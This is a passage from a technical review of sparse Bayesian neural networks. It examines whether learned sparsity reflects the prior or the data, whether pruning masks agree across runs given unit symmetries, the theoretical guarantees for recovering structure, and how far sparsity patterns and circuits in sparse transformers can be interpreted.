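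### How much of the sparsity comes from the prior?

In all the experiments above, the researchers chose the sparsity. A spike-and-slab sampler instead infers it as part of the posterior, so the result could in principle show how many weights the task needs. On the Boston data, however, the sparsity that the sticky samplers of Arnstad and colleagues reached stayed close to the level implied by the prior inclusion probability $w$. It was 64 to 69% at $w=0.3$, where the prior sets 70% of the weights to zero on average, and 85 to 89% at $w=0.1$.

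Comparing two values of $w$ helps to separate the influence of the data from that of the prior. When $w$ goes from 0.3 to 0.1, the number of weights in use would fall by a factor of three if the prior alone determined it, and would stay the same if the data alone did. The table gives the share of weights that the sticky ZigZag kept on each data set, with the actual factor in the last column.

| Network and data | Weights | Kept at $w=0.3$ | Kept at $w=0.1$ | Factor |
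|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, energy | 450 | 50% | 38% | 1.3 |
| Small, yacht | 350 | 44% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Small, concrete | 450 | 39% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Small, Boston | 700 | 33% | 14% | 2.4 |
| Medium, energy | 5,450 | 33% | 13% | 2.5 |
| Medium, yacht | 5,350 | 32% | 13% | 2.5 |
| Medium, concrete | 5,450 | 32% | 12% | 2.7 |
| Medium, Boston | 5,700 | 31% | 11% | 2.8 |

The data clearly influenced sparsity in the small networks for energy and yacht, while the prior largely determined it in every medium network. This makes sense because the medium Boston network, for example, has about twelve weights for every training record, so the data can hardly inform each weight separately.

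The number of weights kept also grows with network size. On the energy data at $w=0.1$, the small network kept about 170 weights and the medium one about 700, with almost the same prediction errors (0.35 and 0.36). If the posterior measured how many weights the task needs, the two counts should be much closer.

Even the small networks' departures from the prior may be partly an artefact of running the chains too briefly. The chains on these data sets start from a MAP estimate that uses every weight, so a chain that has not run long enough keeps too many. The two sticky samplers target the same posterior and should agree on its sparsity. On the small energy network at $w=0.1$, however, the ZigZag set 62% of the weights to zero and the Boomerang 51%, so at least one had not converged. A simple test would be to start one chain with every weight and another with almost none, and check whether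 they end at the same sparsity.

This test matters most for the MNIST runs, because their chains started from networks that were already pruned. The feed-forward run, with $w=0.05$, was limited to one million events for about 270,000 parameters. That is fewer than four events per parameter, counting every reversal, freeze and thaw. The run's final sparsity of 98% must still depend heavily on where the chain started.

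Variational inference does not avoid the problem. With $w=0.3$, the latent binary network set 88% of the medium network's weights to zero on all four data sets. Four different tasks are unlikely to need the same share of the weights, so this figure probably depends more on the fitting method and the prior than on the task.

A sweep of $w$ can still be informative if one looks at the small gaps between the prior and the posterior. Let $K$ be the number of weights, $k$ the number in use, and $p(\mathcal D\mid w)$ the evidence, which is the probability of the data after averaging over all masks and weights. Differentiating the log evidence under the spike-and-slab prior gives

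$$\frac{d\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)}{d\log\frac{w}{1-w}}=\mathbb E[k\mid\mathcal D,w]-Kw.$$

The right-hand side is the average number of weights in use under the posterior minus the average under the prior. When the posterior average is higher, increasing $w$ would raise the evidence. The evidence can peak only where the two averages are equal.

On the small Boston network, the ZigZag kept about 98 weights at $w=0.1$, where the prior average is 70, and 231 at $w=0.3$, where the prior average is 210. Multiplying the average excess over the prior, about 25 weights, by the 1.35 rise in the log odds of $w$ gives an increase of roughly 33 in the log evidence. The Boomerang's figures give about 52. These are rough estimates from two points and rounded percentages, and any failure of the chains to converge would affect them. But they suggest that the data strongly favour $w=0.3$ over $w=0.1$, even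 though the achieved sparsity seems only to follow the prior. Prediction error on this network is consistent with this, as it kept improving until $w$ reached about 0.5.

The width of the slab also affects how long a weight stays frozen at zero. Doubling the width while raising $w$ from 0.1 to 0.18 leaves the thawing rate unchanged. Arnstad and colleagues fixed the width in advance for each experiment, so varying $w$ alone covers only one of the two settings that control sparsity.

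A more direct approach, which Arnstad and colleagues leave to future work, is to put a prior on $w$ and sample it along with the weights. With a uniform prior, and given a mask with $k$ of $K$ weights in use, $w$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+K-k$. If the data carried no information about the mask, both $w$ and the sparsity would range over the whole interval from 0 to 1 in a long run, so a narrow posterior for $w$ would be evidence that the data determined the sparsity. However, the chain would move slowly. With 231 of 700 weights in use, each update draws $w$ from a distribution with mean 0.33 and a standard deviation of only 0.02, so $w$ can change substantially only as weights gradually enter and leave the network.

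## Do repeated runs learn the same sparsity pattern?

Even if the data determine how many weights a network needs, they may not determine which ones. In the most direct test, researchers trained and pruned the same network several times from the same starting weights, and the resulting masks overlapped about as much as random masks would. Masks agree much more when the runs also share part of their randomness, or when they all prune one finished network. These results come from pruning and from methods that optimise a mask. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how closely masks from independent samplers agree.

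### Measuring agreement

Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of weights that two masks keep, both at sparsity $s$. The simplest measure of their overlap is the share of $A$ that $B$ also keeps, $|A\cap B|/|A|$. The Jaccard overlap divides instead by the number of weights that at least one mask keeps, $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$. If two masks each keep 27,000 weights of ResNet-20 and have 9,000 in common, they share a third of their weights, and their Jaccard overlap is $9{,}000/45{,}000 = 0.2$.

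Random masks overlap too. If two masks each keep a random fraction $1-s$ of the weights, each mask shares on average a fraction $1-s$ of its kept weights with the other, and their Jaccard overlap is about $(1-s)/(1+s)$. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) uses this Jaccard formula as its chance level.

| Sparsity | Share in common by chance | Jaccard overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.333 |
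| 80% | 20% | 0.111 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.053 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.026 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.005 |

A Jaccard overlap of 0.05 is therefore no better than chance at 90% sparsity, but ten times chance at 99%.

These chance levels are too low if the masks remove more from some layers than from others. The Erdős–Rényi rule, for example, keeps a larger share of the weights in small layers. Under this rule, two random masks for the Fashion-MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units share 12.5% of the weights they keep at 95% overall sparsity, compared with 5% in the table. Blank inputs also raise the overlap. If half the pixels are blank and every mask drops their weights, two masks at 90% sparsity share 20% of the weights they keep, even if they choose those weights at random from the rest. The chance level has to account for both effects, or overlap due only to layer sizes and blank pixels will look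 like a reproducible pattern.

A Bayesian run produces a mask for every draw, and those masks differ from one another. If $\rho_j$ is the inclusion probability of weight $j$, two independent draws from the same posterior share about

$$\frac{\sum_j\rho_j^2}{\sum_j\rho_j}$$

of their weights. When every $\rho_j$ is 0.1, the share is 10%, the same as chance. When a tenth of the weights have an inclusion probability of 0.9 and the others about 0.01, it is 81%. Two runs disagree in a way that matters only if their draws overlap less than independent draws from a single posterior would. It is easier to compare the inclusion probabilities of the two runs directly.

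### Why symmetry blurs the pattern

Swapping two hidden units of a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. If the prior treats all units of the layer alike, the posterior density doesn't change either. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) show in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that the posterior is then an even mixture over all orderings of the units. They trained networks with two hidden units 10,000 times on simple data and plotted the output weights, and the main mode appeared twice, as mirror images. A network with two hidden layers of 200 units has about $10^{750}$ orderings.

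Matching weights of different hidden units therefore have the same inclusion probability. In the Fashion-MNIST network, the 200 weights that leave a given pixel all share one value. Units can swap places within each of the two hidden layers, so all 40,000 weights between those layers share one value. The last layer has one value for each of the ten classes. The network's 198,800 weights therefore have at most 795 different inclusion probabilities, 784 of them for weights that leave the pixels. Laurent and colleagues say that all weights in a layer have the same distribution, but this is exact only between two hidden layers. Weights from different inputs can have different distributions.

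Consider a network with two hidden units, one useful input, one useless input and a prior inclusion probability of 0.1. One hidden unit is enough to carry the useful input, and the other is idle, with an outgoing weight of zero. The idle unit's incoming weights don't affect the predictions, so they follow the prior and are in use 10% of the time. Suppose the busy unit always uses the weight from the useful input and uses the weight from the useless input 2% of the time.

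| Chain | Useful input to unit 1 | Useful input to unit 2 | Useless input to unit 1 | Useless input to unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays where unit 1 is busy | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Stays where unit 2 is busy | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Moves freely between the two | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The first two chains seem to disagree completely, although both describe the same function. The third chain has sampled the whole posterior, and its pattern is less clear, with an inclusion probability of about one half for each weight from the useful input. The pattern is even less clear in wider layers. With 50 hidden units, five of them active, every weight from the useful input has an inclusion probability of 0.19, compared with 0.09 for weights from the useless input. Keeping only weights with an inclusion probability above one half would then remove all of them, even though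 every draw uses the useful input.

A sharp pattern from a single run may therefore mean that the chain never left one ordering. Statisticians call this problem label switching in mixture models, and the review *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) connects it to neural networks. *A Comparison of Bayesian Inference Techniques for Sparse Factor Analysis* (2021) describes it in a simpler model, in which $K$ hidden factors explain many measurements. Reordering the factors and flipping their signs gives up to $2^KK!$ equivalent modes, about 3.7 billion for ten factors. The paper's Gibbs sampler usually explored only one of them, because it updates the two halves of the model in turn and can hardly change one half while the other stays fixed.

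Chains in neural networks probably behave the same way. This doesn't affect predictions, because every ordering of the units gives the same ones, but it makes agreement between runs hard to interpret. In most of their experiments, Arnstad and colleagues start all samplers from the same MAP estimate, so two chains could agree on a pattern just because they started with the same ordering. Chains started from different MAP estimates could disagree just because their units are in a different order.

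Networks with the activation $\max(0,x)$ have another symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by five and dividing its outgoing weights by five leaves the function unchanged. This rescaling keeps zero weights at zero, so it doesn't affect masks that a sampler draws under a point-mass prior. But it can change which weights magnitude pruning removes. With a cut-off of 0.15, pruning removes an incoming weight of 0.1 and keeps an outgoing weight of 1. Rescaling changes these weights to 0.5 and 0.2, and pruning then keeps both. A Gaussian prior favours one scaling, but Laurent and colleagues found that a small image network trained with the corresponding penalty never reached it.

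### Repeated training and pruning

Grosse and Backes (2020) made the most detailed measurement in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* They used a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For each, they drew five sets of initial weights and ran the cycle of training, pruning and resetting five times from each set. Runs from the same set differed in the random choices made during training, such as the order of the batches. This gave ten pairs of masks for each set, or 50 in all.

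The masks overlapped about as much as chance predicts. Grosse and Backes then repeated the experiment with part of the training randomness fixed, and the overlap rose well above chance. The table gives ranges for one large inner layer of each network. The descriptions of the sparsity levels are inconsistent, so the overlaps are best compared with the chance levels that Grosse and Backes report.

| Network and layer | Chance | Randomness free | Randomness partly fixed |
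|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST, layer 3 | 10% | Close to 10% | About 30% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10, layer 3 | 5% | Close to 5% | 10–20% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, layer 11 | 2.5% | 0–5% | 5–25% |

When the randomness was allowed to vary between runs, the five masks from one starting point overlapped very little. When each mask kept half the weights, roughly 7 to 10% of the weights in a mask appeared in all five, compared with about 6% expected by chance. By the third round of pruning, no weight appeared in all five.

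Some of the agreement under partly fixed randomness did not come from the data. Grosse and Backes compared masks from networks that started from the same weights but learned different tasks, handwritten digits and clothing. In the fourth layer, these masks shared 7.5 to 15% of their weights, compared with about 5% by chance. Two runs can therefore agree because they share initial weights and random choices, so agreement under a fixed seed is weak evidence that a pattern reflects the task.

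Grosse and Backes also argue that the masks are not reordered copies of one another, because no two of the pruned networks gave identical outputs. This rules out exact copies of whole networks, but the masks could still match fairly well after reordering, since two networks with the same mask give different outputs if their weights differ. Another limitation is that each network trained for only 15 epochs.

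Hayou, He and Dziugaite (2021), in *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning*, isolated the effect of data order by keeping the initial weights fixed and reshuffling the training data for each run, then pruned by magnitude. Across 30 runs of a fully connected network on MNIST, some weights survived pruning in only some runs. The same happened with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Their plots show only the weights that switched, so the overlap between masks is unknown. Hayou et al. suggest that there may be no single best sparse architecture and that a random mask might be a better description.

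In the same paper, Hayou and colleagues trained the pruning probabilities themselves, starting from an existing mask. On ResNet-20 at 60% sparsity, the new mask shared about 93% of its weights with the old one. At 95% sparsity it shared only about 3%, which is no more than chance if the figure counts kept weights. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average, so a slightly better network could have an almost entirely different mask. In a separate MNIST experiment that started from a random mask, most of the trained probabilities in the output layer did not end up close to 0 or 1.

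The pruning method also affects which weights remain. Paganini and Forde (2020), in *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks*, pruned a LeNet on MNIST with several methods, using the same five seeds for each. They found similarly accurate networks whose masks had little or no overlap. They report that the Jaccard distance between masks, one minus their Jaccard overlap, grew with every round, but part of this growth would occur even if the masks were random. Each round removed 20% of the remaining weights, so the overlap expected by chance falls from 0.67 after one round to 0.06 after ten.

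Paganini and Forde did find some regularity at a coarser level. Pruning single weights by magnitude tended to remove whole rows of filters that read the same unimportant input channel, but only when they reset the surviving weights to their initial values after each round. The structure disappeared when they continued training from the current weights, so the pattern was partly a product of the training procedure.

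### Newer measurements

More recent work also finds that masks depend heavily on how the runs are set up. *One Loop, Two Gains* studies active learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses which examples to label next. The runs shared their initial weights and first batch of labelled examples, and their first masks were identical. Once the selection rules picked different examples, the masks diverged sharply. At 95% sparsity, the final Jaccard overlap was still about 0.25, roughly ten times chance, which means two masks shared around 40% of their kept weights. This is consistent with Grosse and Backes's results for partly fixed randomness, since runs that start the same way keep some agreement even when their data differ.

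*Finding Stable Subnetworks at Initialization with Dataset Distillation* (2025) compared masks from real training data with masks from distilled data, a small synthetic set that stands in for the full one. Starting from the same initial weights, the two masks were nearly independent. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Sparse Neural Networks* (McDermott and Cummings, 2023) trained networks pruned with each kind of mask on two orderings of the real data, then measured the loss on the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the loss hardly rose for masks from distilled data, so both runs had reached the same minimum. For masks from real data, it rose in the cases where the dense network was also unstable. A change in data order can therefore lead to a different solution even when the mask is fixed.

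Masks learned on already trained language models are much more reproducible. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) learned which parts of Llama-3.2-1B are needed to identify who received something in a sentence, and the results were highly consistent across five random initializations of the mask. *MechSparse* (2026) chooses which components of a model to fine-tune. Its choices under two seeds had a Jaccard overlap of 0.967 for feed-forward components and 0.560 for attention heads. Many heads had nearly equal scores around the cut-off, so small differences decided which were chosen.

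The symmetry argument explains much of the gap between these results and those of Grosse and Backes. In a finished network, unit 17 is the same unit in every run because the weights no longer change. When a network is trained from scratch, unit 140 may learn the role that unit 17 learned in the previous run.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compared lists of the ten top-ranked items from language models with the same weight sparsity but different seeds. The attention heads that route information were more consistent across seeds than the connections between heads. The lists of heads had Jaccard overlaps of 0.79 to 0.87, or about nine shared items out of ten. The lists describing the circuit's structure had overlaps of 0.41 at 25% sparsity, or about six shared items, and 0.55 at 75%. Each figure is an average over only three pairs of models.

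For Bayesian networks, Kuhn and colleagues expected the stability of a lottery ticket to depend on the prior and on the spread of the fitted weight distributions. Sampled networks could be less stable than pruned ones because the injected noise adds variation, or more stable because inclusion probabilities average over many draws, which should remove some of the chance effects of a single run.

### What theory guarantees

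Sun, Song and Liang (2021) prove in *Consistent Sparse Deep Learning* that, under strong conditions, a sparse Bayesian network can recover the right structure. Their prior for each weight mixes a narrow and a wide normal distribution, with prior inclusion probability $\lambda$. They define the true network as the smallest one that approximates the true function within a tolerance that shrinks as the number of observations $n$ grows.

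Their first theorem concerns predictions. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on networks whose predictions are close to the truth. This is called posterior contraction. Apart from the approximation error of the true network, the squared distance shrinks at the rate

$$\frac{r H\log n+r\log L+s_x\log p}{n},$$

where $r$ is the number of connections in the true network, $H$ its number of layers, $L$ the width of the widest layer, $p$ the number of inputs and $s_x$ the number of inputs that the true network uses. For 100 connections, three layers, a width of 50 and five useful inputs out of 100, the expression is 0.32 at 10,000 observations and 0.005 at a million. The number of inputs hardly matters, because it enters only through a logarithm. Two networks with different masks can both be close to the true function, so the theorem says nothing about which connections are in use.

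For their second theorem, Sun and colleagues first map every network to one representative of its symmetry class by reordering units, flipping signs and rescaling weights. They then compute the inclusion probability $q_i$ of each connection. Let $e_i^*$ be 1 if the true network has connection $i$ and 0 if not. They prove that every $q_i$ converges to $e_i^*$, so keeping the connections with $q_i$ above one half recovers the true mask with probability approaching one.

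The result depends on an identifiability condition. Let $\rho$ be the largest probability, over all connections, that a posterior draw fits about as well as the true network but differs from it at that connection. The condition is that $\rho$ goes to zero. The proof is then short, because the error of any inclusion probability satisfies

$$|q_i-e_i^*|\le P(\text{the draw fits badly}\mid\mathcal D)+\rho.$$

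The first theorem makes the first term small, and the condition does the same for the second. The condition amounts to assuming that only one structure fits well, which is in doubt when repeated runs give different masks. It fails when two inputs carry the same information and the prior does not favor either one. The follow-up *Sparse Deep Learning* (2021) restates both results and notes that networks are generally not identifiable.

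The theory also requires a much stricter prior than samplers use in practice. $\lambda$ must shrink faster than one over the total number of weights, so the expected number of weights in use under the prior eventually falls below one. Under the priors Arnstad and colleagues use for their medium Boston network, the expected number is 570 or 1,710 out of 5,700. The theory's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so samplers with looser priors may still find the right structure, but these theorems do not show that they do.

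In practice, Sun and colleagues train several networks from different starting points instead of sampling. They estimate the inclusion probabilities from each one with a Gaussian approximation, prune, and choose the pruned network with the highest Bayesian evidence. The error of the approximation is of order $r^4/n$, where $r$ is the number of true connections and $n$ is the number of training examples. With ten true connections this is $10{,}000/n$, and with 100 it is $100{,}000{,}000/n$, so the guarantee requires enormous data sets for larger networks. Choosing the run with the highest evidence does not show whether the runs agree.

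In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) studied why single weights are so uninformative in large networks. A network with spare units can split the work of one unit among several copies. If a copy takes a fraction $f$ of the unit's squared weights, its weights are $\sqrt f$ times the originals. Together, the copies compute the same function as the original unit, and the Gaussian prior gives the split network the same density as the original network. For a unit with 13 inputs and two copies, each copy's fraction averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The work therefore tends to be spread across the copies rather than concentrated in one.

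Kobialka and colleagues ran up to 10,000 chains per network on small regression and classification data sets. As the networks got wider, the distribution of each weight looked more like the prior. Weights in the middle layers followed the prior most closely, while those in the first and last layers kept more distinctive shapes. The data still influenced the posterior, because the weights remained strongly correlated. Most of the information was in combinations of weights and can't be seen in the distributions of single weights.

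They used Gaussian priors, whereas under a spike-and-slab prior with $w=0.1$, each extra weight in use lowers the prior odds by a factor of nine. Splitting a unit that has five incoming weights and one outgoing weight adds six weights, which lowers the odds by a factor of about 530,000. The many ways to divide the original unit's output between the two copies offset some of that penalty. A sparse prior should therefore discourage copies, but it does not fix the order of the units.

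### Making runs comparable

One remedy is to match the units of two networks before comparing their masks. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, developed a method for transferring masks in this way:

1. Train dense networks A and B from different initial weights, and find a mask for A by repeated magnitude pruning.
2. Run the training data through both networks and record how strongly each unit responds to each example.
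3. Starting at the input, find the reordering $\pi_l$ of A's units in each layer $l$ that makes their responses most similar to B's.
4. Reorder A's mask $m_l$ to match, as $\pi_l\,m_l\,\pi_{l-1}^\top$, and train B with it from an early point in B's training.

The tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Network B trained better with the reordered mask than with the original one, and the gap widened as sparsity rose from 80% to 97%. Some of the difference between masks from separate runs is therefore only in the order of units. It is unclear how much, because the experiments measure accuracy, not how much the masks overlap. The matching is approximate and worked better in wider networks, so for a standard ResNet-20, a poor match could make two similar patterns look different.

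Matching can also create false agreement. If an algorithm searches many orderings of the units for the one that makes two masks most alike, even random masks will overlap by more than the usual chance level. Matching the units by their responses to data reduces this problem, but the safest way to estimate the chance level is to apply the same procedure to random masks with the same layer sparsities.

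A second option is to fix the order of the units in the model itself. One common rule sorts the units of a layer by their biases. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rochussen, 2024) instead holds certain weights constant so that only one of the equivalent orderings remains, and reports that existing approximate methods then perform better. Constraints can also help chains mix, according to *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*.

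Sorting works badly when units have similar biases. Suppose the biases of two units are 0.50 and 0.55, each with a posterior standard deviation of 0.1. If they vary independently, their order is reversed in about 36% of draws. A weight that is always in use in one unit and never in the other would then have estimated inclusion probabilities of about 0.64 and 0.36 rather than 1 and 0, so the pattern would still be blurred. The factor-analysis comparison instead relabels the draws after sampling. This doesn't interfere with the sampler, but the result still depends on how well the units are matched.

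Quantities that don't depend on the order of the units are simpler to compare, such as the sparsity of each layer, the number of active units and the inclusion probability of each input. Sun and colleagues count an input as in use when a path of kept weights leads from it to the output. Its inclusion probability is the share of draws in which it is in use. In the example with two hidden units, both chains that stayed in one mode would give the useful input an inclusion probability of 1. Sun and colleagues warn that their theorem covers only the inputs of the true network as they define it. It is an open problem whether these are always the inputs that the underlying function depends on, although the method found all the relevant inputs in their simulation.

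Runs can also be compared by the functions they learn instead of by their masks. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) used the mask from pruning a trained dense network as a reference. Choosing weights by the features they compute often gave a more accurate sparse network than choosing them by initial size, even when the resulting mask overlapped less with the reference. For sampled dense networks, Kobialka and colleagues found that predictive quality stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains, although the weights of small networks still differed clearly between chains.

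Two networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions. Paganini and Forde found that equally accurate pruned networks made different mistakes on the test images. Adnan and colleagues found that predictions varied more across networks trained with reordered masks than across repeated runs of the original lottery ticket. Comparing functions therefore requires comparing predictions on individual inputs, including inputs unlike the training data, where networks that agree on the test set can still differ.

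## What can be read from a learned sparsity pattern?

Inputs are the easiest part of a learned sparsity pattern to interpret, because each input represents the same variable in every training run, whereas hidden units can swap places between runs. There is much less evidence that individual hidden weights can be interpreted in Bayesian networks. The best evidence that this is possible comes from language models trained without Bayesian methods.

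A plausible reading can still be wrong, so it should pass three tests:

- When researchers generate the data themselves and know which inputs or interactions matter, the reading should find them.
- Independent runs with equal accuracy should lead to the same reading. The accuracy has to be equal because agreement alone is easy to get: a method that removes every weight always agrees with itself.
- Removing the weights that the reading names should have the effect it predicts, and removing as many other kept weights should not.

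### Which inputs does the network use?

Arnstad and colleagues mapped the inclusion probabilities of the weights attached to each MNIST pixel and found low values where pixels carry no information. Weights on always-blank pixels still follow the prior, which keeps 5% of them. This makes a weight on a blank pixel more likely to be in use than an average first-layer weight. Only about 2% of the weights in the whole sparse feed-forward network are nonzero, and the first layer has three quarters of all the weights, so its average can't be much above 3%.

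An inclusion probability should therefore be compared with the prior, not with zero. A value near the prior suggests that the data do not inform the weight. A lower value is evidence against including the weight, for instance because a random value there would disturb the predictions on training images. The probabilities for informative pixels are rough estimates because the chain had probably not converged.

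The zeros on blank pixels also help explain why the sparse network withstood noisy test images better than the dense sampled one. Noise on blank pixels adds variance to each hidden unit's input in proportion to the sum of the squared weights on those pixels. The nonzero weights there follow the same bell curve in both networks, so the sparse network receives about a twentieth of the variance, which makes the noise's standard deviation about 4.5 times smaller. The MAP estimates did better still, probably because the prior pulls their weights on blank pixels all the way to zero. LeNet-5 gets no such benefit from sparsity because all its filters also pass over informative pixels.

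The weights that remain in the sparse network's first layer form patterns like pen strokes, similar to those from ordinary training, while the dense sampler's weights look like noise. The plots show the four hidden units with the largest input weights in the last draw of each chain. The sparse chain started from a pruned network, so some of the strokes may come from that network. Starting a chain from a random sparse network would show whether the sampler finds them by itself.

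#### Letting inputs skip layers

In an ordinary network, an input can affect the output only through hidden units. *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, 2025) extends the latent binary network with connections that take inputs directly to later layers. A linear effect then needs only one weight, from the input to the output. That weight has no hidden unit at either end, so reordering the hidden units does not affect its inclusion probability.

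They also show that the network is linear in its inputs near each data point:

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_{j}\beta_jx_j.$$

The slope $\beta_j$ describes how input $j$ affects the prediction at a given point. For the function $2\max(0,x_1-0.5)+x_2$, the slopes for the first and second inputs are 2 and 1 at $x_1=1$, and 0 and 1 at $x_1=0$. An input with no path of kept weights to the output has a slope of exactly zero everywhere, which a dense network almost never produces. Each posterior draw has its own slopes, so the spread across draws measures how uncertain the explanation is. However, the slopes describe the fitted network, and two correlated inputs can share an effect in many ways that fit the data equally well.

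#### Scoring inputs by their paths

Saha, Liu and Liang (2024), in *Efficient Model Compression for Bayesian Neural Networks*, turned the inclusion probabilities of single weights into a score for each input. They multiply the probabilities along every path from the input to the output and average over all paths. With one hidden layer of $H$ units, the score of input $j$ is

$$\psi_j=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}p_{jh}\,q_h,$$

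where $p_{jh}$ is the inclusion probability of the weight from the input to unit $h$, and $q_h$ that of the weight from unit $h$ to the output. If an input has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for its weights to two units, and those units have output probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, its score is 0.37. Swapping the two units leaves the score unchanged. Saha and colleagues then rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The rescaled score can rank inputs, but it cannot show that all of them matter or that none do.

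Their simulations test recovery of a planted structure. They generated 2,000 observations in which each input was active with a probability of 20%, and kept the 20% of inputs with the highest scores. About 90% of the decisions to keep or drop an input were correct. With 100 inputs, 20 of them active, that means finding 15 active inputs and wrongly keeping five inactive ones. The score clearly helps, since dropping every input would be right 80% of the time and keeping a random 20% would be right 68% of the time. The effect sizes ranged from 0.5 to 50 in the main setting with 100 inputs, so the missed inputs may well be the weakest ones.

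Keeping a fixed fifth of the inputs works badly when the true share of active inputs is different. Saha and colleagues therefore also chose the cut-off by cross-validation, which compares prediction errors on held-out parts of the data. Accuracy then stayed above 80% whatever the true share.

The probabilities behind these scores are less informative than they look. Saha and colleagues use a narrow bell curve as the spike, a wide one as the slab, and a variational fit that treats each weight's size and its switch as independent. The fitted probability then depends only on the prior and on $\mu^2+\sigma^2$, the weight's squared mean plus its squared spread. In their regression experiments, the spike has a standard deviation of 0.0025, the slab has one of 2.7, and the prior probability is one half, so the fitted probability passes one half when $\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$ reaches 0.009. A weight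 with a mean of zero and a spread of 0.02 therefore has a fitted probability of almost one, although nothing suggests that the network needs it.

If an input is always blank, the fit of its weights depends only on the prior. Under these settings the correct inclusion probability is one half, but the objective has two equally good solutions, one at the spike with a probability of 0.0015 and one at the slab with a probability of almost one. The starting values would decide which solution the optimiser finds, so a high score alone does not show that an input is useful. Refitting without the input is a better check, and Saha and colleagues' refitted networks predicted better on new data in most of their simulations.

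### One mask for all draws, or one for each?

Each of four thousand posterior draws can have a different mask, but a reader wants a single pattern. In their work on Dirichlet priors, Arnstad and colleagues compared two ways to prune. One removes the smallest weights of each draw separately. The other averages each weight's absolute value over all draws, builds a single mask from the averages and applies it to every draw.

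Their prior gives each hidden unit $j$ a variance budget, which a Dirichlet distribution divides among the unit's incoming weights:

$$w_{jk}\sim\mathcal N(0,\tau^2\lambda_j^2\xi_{jk}),\qquad \sum_k\xi_{jk}=1.$$

The scale $\tau$ is shared by the whole layer, $\lambda_j$ is specific to unit $j$, and $\xi_{jk}$ is the share of the unit's budget that goes to input $k$. With the chosen Dirichlet setting, a few inputs usually get most of the budget, so the inputs compete. The version called the Dirichlet horseshoe gives $\lambda_j$ the same half-Cauchy prior as the horseshoe.

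They trained networks with one hidden layer of 16 units using the No-U-Turn sampler. Simulated data came from a function in which only five of ten inputs matter:

$$10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20\big(x_3-\tfrac12\big)^2+10x_4+5x_5.$$

With independent inputs, the three sparsity-inducing priors tolerated pruning about equally well, and much better than a Gaussian prior. With correlated inputs, the Dirichlet horseshoe kept the error low over the widest range of sparsity. The difference was larger on Abalone, a data set for predicting the age of shellfish from eight measurements. When each draw had its own mask, the error under the Dirichlet horseshoe hardly changed until about 90% sparsity, while the error under the ordinary horseshoe began to rise at 40 to 50%. With a single mask for all draws, the error under the ordinary horseshoe rose even faster.

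Comparing how well separate masks for each draw and a single mask for all draws predict can indicate whether the draws use the same weights. Suppose one hidden unit uses an input in half the draws, and another unit uses it in the other half. Separate masks keep the useful weight in every draw, but a single mask with room for only one of the two weights removes the useful one in half the draws. If a single mask predicts as well as separate ones, the draws probably use mostly the same weights. However, a single mask that drops whole inputs would also predict as well, even if the order of the hidden units differed between draws.

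These results show which masks preserve predictions but not which masks recover the planted structure. Arnstad and colleagues did not report whether either mask drops the five useless inputs or links $x_1$ to $x_2$, although their simulated function allows a precise test. In a network with one hidden layer, two inputs can interact only if at least one active unit receives both. Without such a unit, the output is a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$, which cannot reproduce the sine term. A correct mask must therefore keep an active unit connected to both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and it should also have few or no weights from inputs six to ten.

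Their comparison with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs, gives only loose support. Under the Dirichlet horseshoe, the Abalone inputs with the largest network weights were shucked weight (the weight of the meat), height, whole weight and viscera weight, in that order. Arnstad and colleagues consider this consistent with the SHAP values, but height ranks only sixth of the eight inputs by SHAP value, at 0.21 compared with 2.23 for whole weight, and shell weight ranks third despite not being among the inputs with the largest network weights. Many of the measurements are strongly correlated, so a large network weight on one may partly cancel a large network weight on another.

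Weak effects are also easy to lose. In a linear regression with five nonzero true coefficients (3, −2, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.2) and five zeros, the Dirichlet priors held the zero coefficients closest to zero but also shrank the coefficient of 0.2 more than the horseshoe prior did. A missing connection is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

The sampler also had trouble with these priors. With 100 observations, the ratio of divergent steps (steps with a large numerical error) to draws was 0.59 under the Dirichlet horseshoe and 0.004 under the Gaussian prior. The chains gave similar predictions but agreed less well on the weights, which matter more for reading a mask.

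### Circuits in sparse transformers

The strongest case for reading hidden weights comes from OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), in which researchers trained language models with most of their weights forced to zero. They then looked for each model's circuit, the smallest part that could still do a simple task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those in dense models with a similar loss on general text.

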